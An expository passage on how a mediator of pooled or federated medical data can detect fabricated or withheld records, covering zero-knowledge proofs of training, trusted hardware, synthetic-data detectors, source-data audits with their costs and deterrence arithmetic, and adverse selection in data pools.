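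A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, apply the idea to XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. The owner of a model $M$ proves that it knows a dataset $D$ for which

$$C_D=\mathrm{Com}(D;\rho),\qquad C_M=\mathrm{Com}(M;r),\qquad M=\mathrm{Train}(D).$$

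The commitments $C_D$ and $C_M$ are public, while the dataset, the model and the random numbers $\rho$ and $r$ stay secret. A hospital that invented its patients still knows the dataset it committed to, so it passes. Apart from limits on the size of numbers, the protocol requires only that every label in the records is 0 or 1.

The protocol saves time by checking the finished trees instead of repeating the training. It follows each record to the end of its branch, adds up totals from the ends of the branches to the root, and confirms that no other split would have scored higher. Checking 100 trees took 19 minutes and 52 gigabytes of communication on a breast-cancer dataset of 569 records, and 22 minutes and 61 gigabytes on about 30,000 credit records, amounts that would be practical for three hospitals.

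Proofs of training take far longer for neural networks. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a mid-sized image network, so a thousand steps would take about ten days. Their own system avoids this by proving only the model's performance, so it establishes nothing about the training data. The developer commits to a language model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. Proving the model's main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

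A mediator that holds the pooled data and trains the model itself doesn't need a proof of training from the parties. Such a proof could help in federated learning, where the parties train on their own data. The overvaluation attack described earlier works because a hospital can secretly train on different blocks of data from those the server requested. If the hospital had to commit to its blocks and prove which ones it used, the attack would fail.

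The parties could also use such proofs to check the mediator. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and model and later proves the result of any calculation an auditor requests. A mediator could commit to its secret test set in the same way and prove that each payment follows from the agreed formula. The hospitals could then check the mediator's arithmetic, but they would still have to trust its choice of test patients.

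Before such proofs became practical for any but the simplest models, researchers looked for less demanding substitutes. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) surveyed methods for checking participants with and without a central server. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that developers hand over their training data and the intermediate versions of the model. A language model fits text unusually well just after training on it, so a verifier can test whether each version fits the data that the developer reports using just before it. The developer must also derive the order of the data from a code calculated from the whole dataset, which makes it hard to find another dataset afterwards that would explain the same model.

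These tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are not provably secure and can miss small amounts of undisclosed data. The verifier also has to see everything, which hospitals may not be able to allow. Like the cryptographic proofs, the tests check which data the developer used, not where the data came from.

### Signatures, trusted hardware and sensors

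Someone could vouch for the data with a digital signature. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs each dataset, and a company that trains a language model on one proves that the model is tied to signed data. The security analysis assumes that the authority is honest and signs only genuine datasets. When hospitals pool their data, the hospital is the party under suspicion, so its own signature adds no assurance. An outside body would have to sign instead, and it would need its own way of checking the patients.

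The proof also appears to link the model only weakly to the data. Its equations involve the signature, the change in the model's weights and some random vectors, but not the records themselves, so nothing seems to stop a company from training on other data and attaching the details of the signed dataset.

Trusted hardware does a similar job to proofs of training with much less overhead. It runs programs in a protected area that the rest of the machine's software cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's key (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extend the signed measurement to the dataset, the operation and the result. Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so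 their system fingerprints each record as the program reads it and combines the fingerprints into a total that is the same in any order. On an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, this slowed common operations by less than 11%.

A federated server could use this system to confirm that every hospital ran the agreed program on the same file in every round. However, Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware, and a hospital that trains on its own machine can physically tamper with it. Even if the hardware were perfectly secure, the signed fingerprint would cover the 100 invented patients along with the 200 real ones.

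Signing the data closer to the patient leaves less room to fabricate it. A blood pressure monitor with a built-in secret key could sign each reading together with the time and the monitor's serial number, so nobody could just type in a number. But a nurse could still measure the same arm 100 times, and the monitor's signature wouldn't cover the diagnosis, which comes from a doctor.

Provenance records, which log where each value came from and who changed it, have a similar limit. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a COVID-19 trial in which 15 sites sent laboratory results and medications automatically from their patient records to the trial's database. This prevents values from being changed during the transfer, but each site still controls what its staff enter in the patient records.

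### Detecting invented records from the data alone

The usual test for generated data trains a classifier to tell two samples apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the samples look alike. *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild* (2025) notes that most such tests for tables compare samples from the same dataset. A mediator has no verified sample of a hospital's patients to compare with, so it needs a detector that works on tables it has never seen. *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (Kindji, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) presents one that was 7 percentage points more accurate than the only earlier published method. Adapting it to new tables added another 7 points.

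Even a mediocre detector can be useful when it is applied to many records. Suppose it flags 80% of invented records and 20% of real ones. An honest hospital reporting 300 patients would get about 60 flags, give or take 7, while a hospital that invented 100 of its 300 patients would get about 120. The difference is obvious if the detector's error rates are the same at every hospital. But if an honest hospital treats unusual patients and the detector flags 40% of their records, that hospital also gets about 120 flags.

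Language models still make mistakes that a well-informed mediator could spot. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* compared real hip-fracture patients with records that three language models generated from summary statistics. All three models matched the average age to within 0.2 years. On a score of independence in daily activities at admission, real patients averaged 15.9. Gemini 3.8 Flash's records matched that average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 14.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 4.9. None of the models reproduced the relationships between measurements, which the prompts had not included. The hospital with 200 real patients could take those relationships from its own records and add them to the prompt.

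*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the medical journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% and fabricated data in 26%. According to the same article, fabricated records can be statistically plausible and contain no obvious anomalies, so nobody knows how many the editors missed.

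Some of the journals' methods don't carry over to a pool. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. For example, 28 patients whose ages are whole numbers cannot have a mean age of 65.19, because the nearest possible values are 65.18 and 65.21. The test can catch an invented average but not invented records, because an average calculated from records is always possible. Another method looks for trial groups whose starting characteristics are implausible under random assignment. It doesn't apply to a pool because the hospitals do not assign patients to groups at random.

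### Auditing a sample against the original files

An audit checks the submitted data against other records. In clinical trials, monitors compare the trial's database with patients' medical records, a practice called *source data verification*. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that this accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's total cost. Verification also finds errors that statistical review would miss. In *Effectiveness of remote risk-based monitoring*, about 40% of the errors in critical data were detectable only by comparison with the source.

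One funder of the COVID-19 trial insisted on an audit after the trial's treatment groups had closed, which produced unusually detailed cost figures. The auditors checked 340,532 entries for 333 patients and changed 0.36% of the entries. This took 61,073 hours of work and cost $6.1 million, or about $18 per entry. At that rate, checking a heart-disease record with 13 measurements and a diagnosis would cost about $250.

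Abbasi and colleagues judged the audit unnecessary because it changed none of the trial's conclusions. That is good evidence about honest mistakes in a well-run trial, but little evidence about whether auditors would catch a forger. In the Florida case described at the start, the culprits falsified the trial documents as well as the database entries, so the two could have matched. An auditor who suspects this needs evidence that the hospital does not control, such as an outside laboratory's invoices, an insurer's claims or the patients themselves.

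### How much auditing is enough

Suppose a lie is worth $g$ to a party, the auditor detects it with probability $p$, and a party that is caught loses $F$, including any payment it has to return. The lie then earns $g-pF$ on average, so it does not pay if

$$pF\ge g.$$

If the auditor checks each record with probability $r$ and recognises a false record with probability $s$, the chance of catching a party with $k$ false records is

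$$p=1-(1-rs)^k.$$

Suppose two hospitals each gain $5,000 by lying in a dataset of 300 records. One invents 100 patients at $50 each, and the other changes three diagnoses to hide its rare cases. In the table, the auditor is assumed to recognise 80% of the false records it checks, at $250 per check.

| Share of records audited | Cost of audit | Chance of catching 100 invented patients | Penalty needed | Chance of catching 3 changed diagnoses | Penalty needed |
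|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | $1,500 | 80% | $6,200 | 5% | $106,000 |
| 10% | $7,500 | Over 99% | $5,000 | 22% | $22,600 |
| 50% | $37,500 | Over 99% | $5,000 | 78% | $6,400 |

Large-scale fabrication is easier to deter than a small but valuable lie. The table understates the difficulty of deterring changed diagnoses, because a deliberate change can look exactly like an honest mistake. If honest hospitals make mistakes at the rate found in the COVID-19 trial, an audit of 30 records per hospital would find at least one mistake at 78% of them. A mediator that punished every mismatch would therefore punish most honest hospitals. It has to tolerate a few errors, so a careful liar could get away with some false records.

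The auditor would also miss the rare cases if the hospital deleted them instead of changing them. To find withheld records, the auditor has to choose patients from the hospital's register and check whether they appear in the submission.

According to the inequality, the mediator could save money by auditing rarely and punishing severely. If it audited one hospital in five and checked 10% of each audited hospital's records, the average cost would fall to $1,500 per hospital, and a $25,000 penalty would still deter the hospital with 100 invented patients.

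Limited liability caps the penalty. A party cannot lose more than it has, and a company set up only to sell data may have almost nothing. If the mediator can recover at most $10,000, it needs at least a 50% chance of detection to deter a $5,000 lie. To reach that chance for the three changed diagnoses, it would have to audit 26% of the records at a cost of about $19,000, nearly four times what the lie is worth. If it can recover less than $5,000, the lie is profitable even when detection is certain.

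Privacy law limits the chance of detecting false data. To audit a hospital's records, an auditor has to match each one to a named patient's file. People who join a clinical trial usually agree to this, but ordinary patients have not, and the hospital may have no right to show their files to an outsider. If the law allows the auditor to see only the files of patients who consent, the hospital can claim that its invented patients refused. Hospitals often remove names before they share data, so they would also have to keep a list that links each submitted record to a patient. In federated learning, the mediator never receives the records, so the hospital would first have to commit to a fixed set of them.

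### When only the party knows how good its data are

A party can also know that its data are genuine but poor when the mediator does not. Economists call this problem *adverse selection*. In the standard example, buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars withdraw, which lowers the average quality and then the price. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) proves that a data pool can collapse in the same way.

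In their model, every party wants a model that works well for a target population, but each can collect records only from its own. They measure the quality of party $j$'s data by

$$\theta_j=\sup_g\,\lvert R_j(g)-R_0(g)\rvert,$$

where $R_j(g)$ is the error of model $g$ on the party's own population and $R_0(g)$ is its error on the target. A high $\theta_j$ means poor data. Each record costs $c$ to collect, and each unit of error costs the party $a$.

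If the mediator knows everyone's quality, the best arrangement includes every party but takes records only from those with the best data. In a simplified version of this arrangement, each of the $L$ contributors supplies

$$n_j=\frac{\bar N}{L}+\frac{2a}{c}\,(\theta_j-\bar\theta)$$

records. $\bar N$ is the total that the pool needs, and $\bar\theta$ is the contributors' average quality. Contributors with better data supply fewer records, because they gain less from the pool and would leave if the mediator asked for more. Suppose $a/c$ is 1,000, so that a party would collect one more record to cut its error by 0.1 percentage points. A hospital whose $\theta_j$ is 0.05 below the average then supplies 100 fewer records than the average contributor.

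If the mediator doesn't know the quality of each contributor's data and asks them to report it, every contributor claims to have the best possible data so that it can supply less. Contributors with good data then do better on their own. Capitaine and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium without randomised strategies, the pool is either empty or contains only the contributor with the worst data.

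Payments could prevent this. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a generalisation of the second-price auction described earlier, would make honesty a dominant strategy, but it requires paying money to at least one party. For pools that cannot pay, Capitaine and colleagues use imperfect verification. The mediator requests a small sample of records from each party, rather than asking about quality, and estimates $\theta_j$ by comparing the sample with a few records from the target population.

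For yes-or-no diagnoses, the mediator reverses every diagnosis in the party's sample, mixes these records with the target records, and trains a classifier on the mixture. The estimate is 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two sets of records. If the party's data follow the same pattern as the target, no classifier can fit both sets, so the error rates add up to about 1 and the estimate is close to zero. If all the party's diagnoses are wrong, reversing them makes them right, so the classifier can fit both sets and the estimate is close to 1.

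The mediator uses the estimates to decide how many more records to request. To allow for errors, it asks each party for slightly fewer than the estimates suggest, so that nobody has a reason to leave. Capitaine and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every party joining is then an equilibrium. The estimates become more accurate as the samples grow, and their error rises only slowly with the number of parties.

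The proof assumes that each party's sample is a random draw from its real population. A hospital that picked its best records, or invented better ones, would look more accurate than it is and could therefore supply less data. The practical version also assumes that the parties have the target records, so a hospital could submit copies of them and receive a perfect estimate of zero. To rule out such cheating, the mediator would have to choose the patients from the hospital's register itself and check their files, with the same costs and legal obstacles as any other audit.
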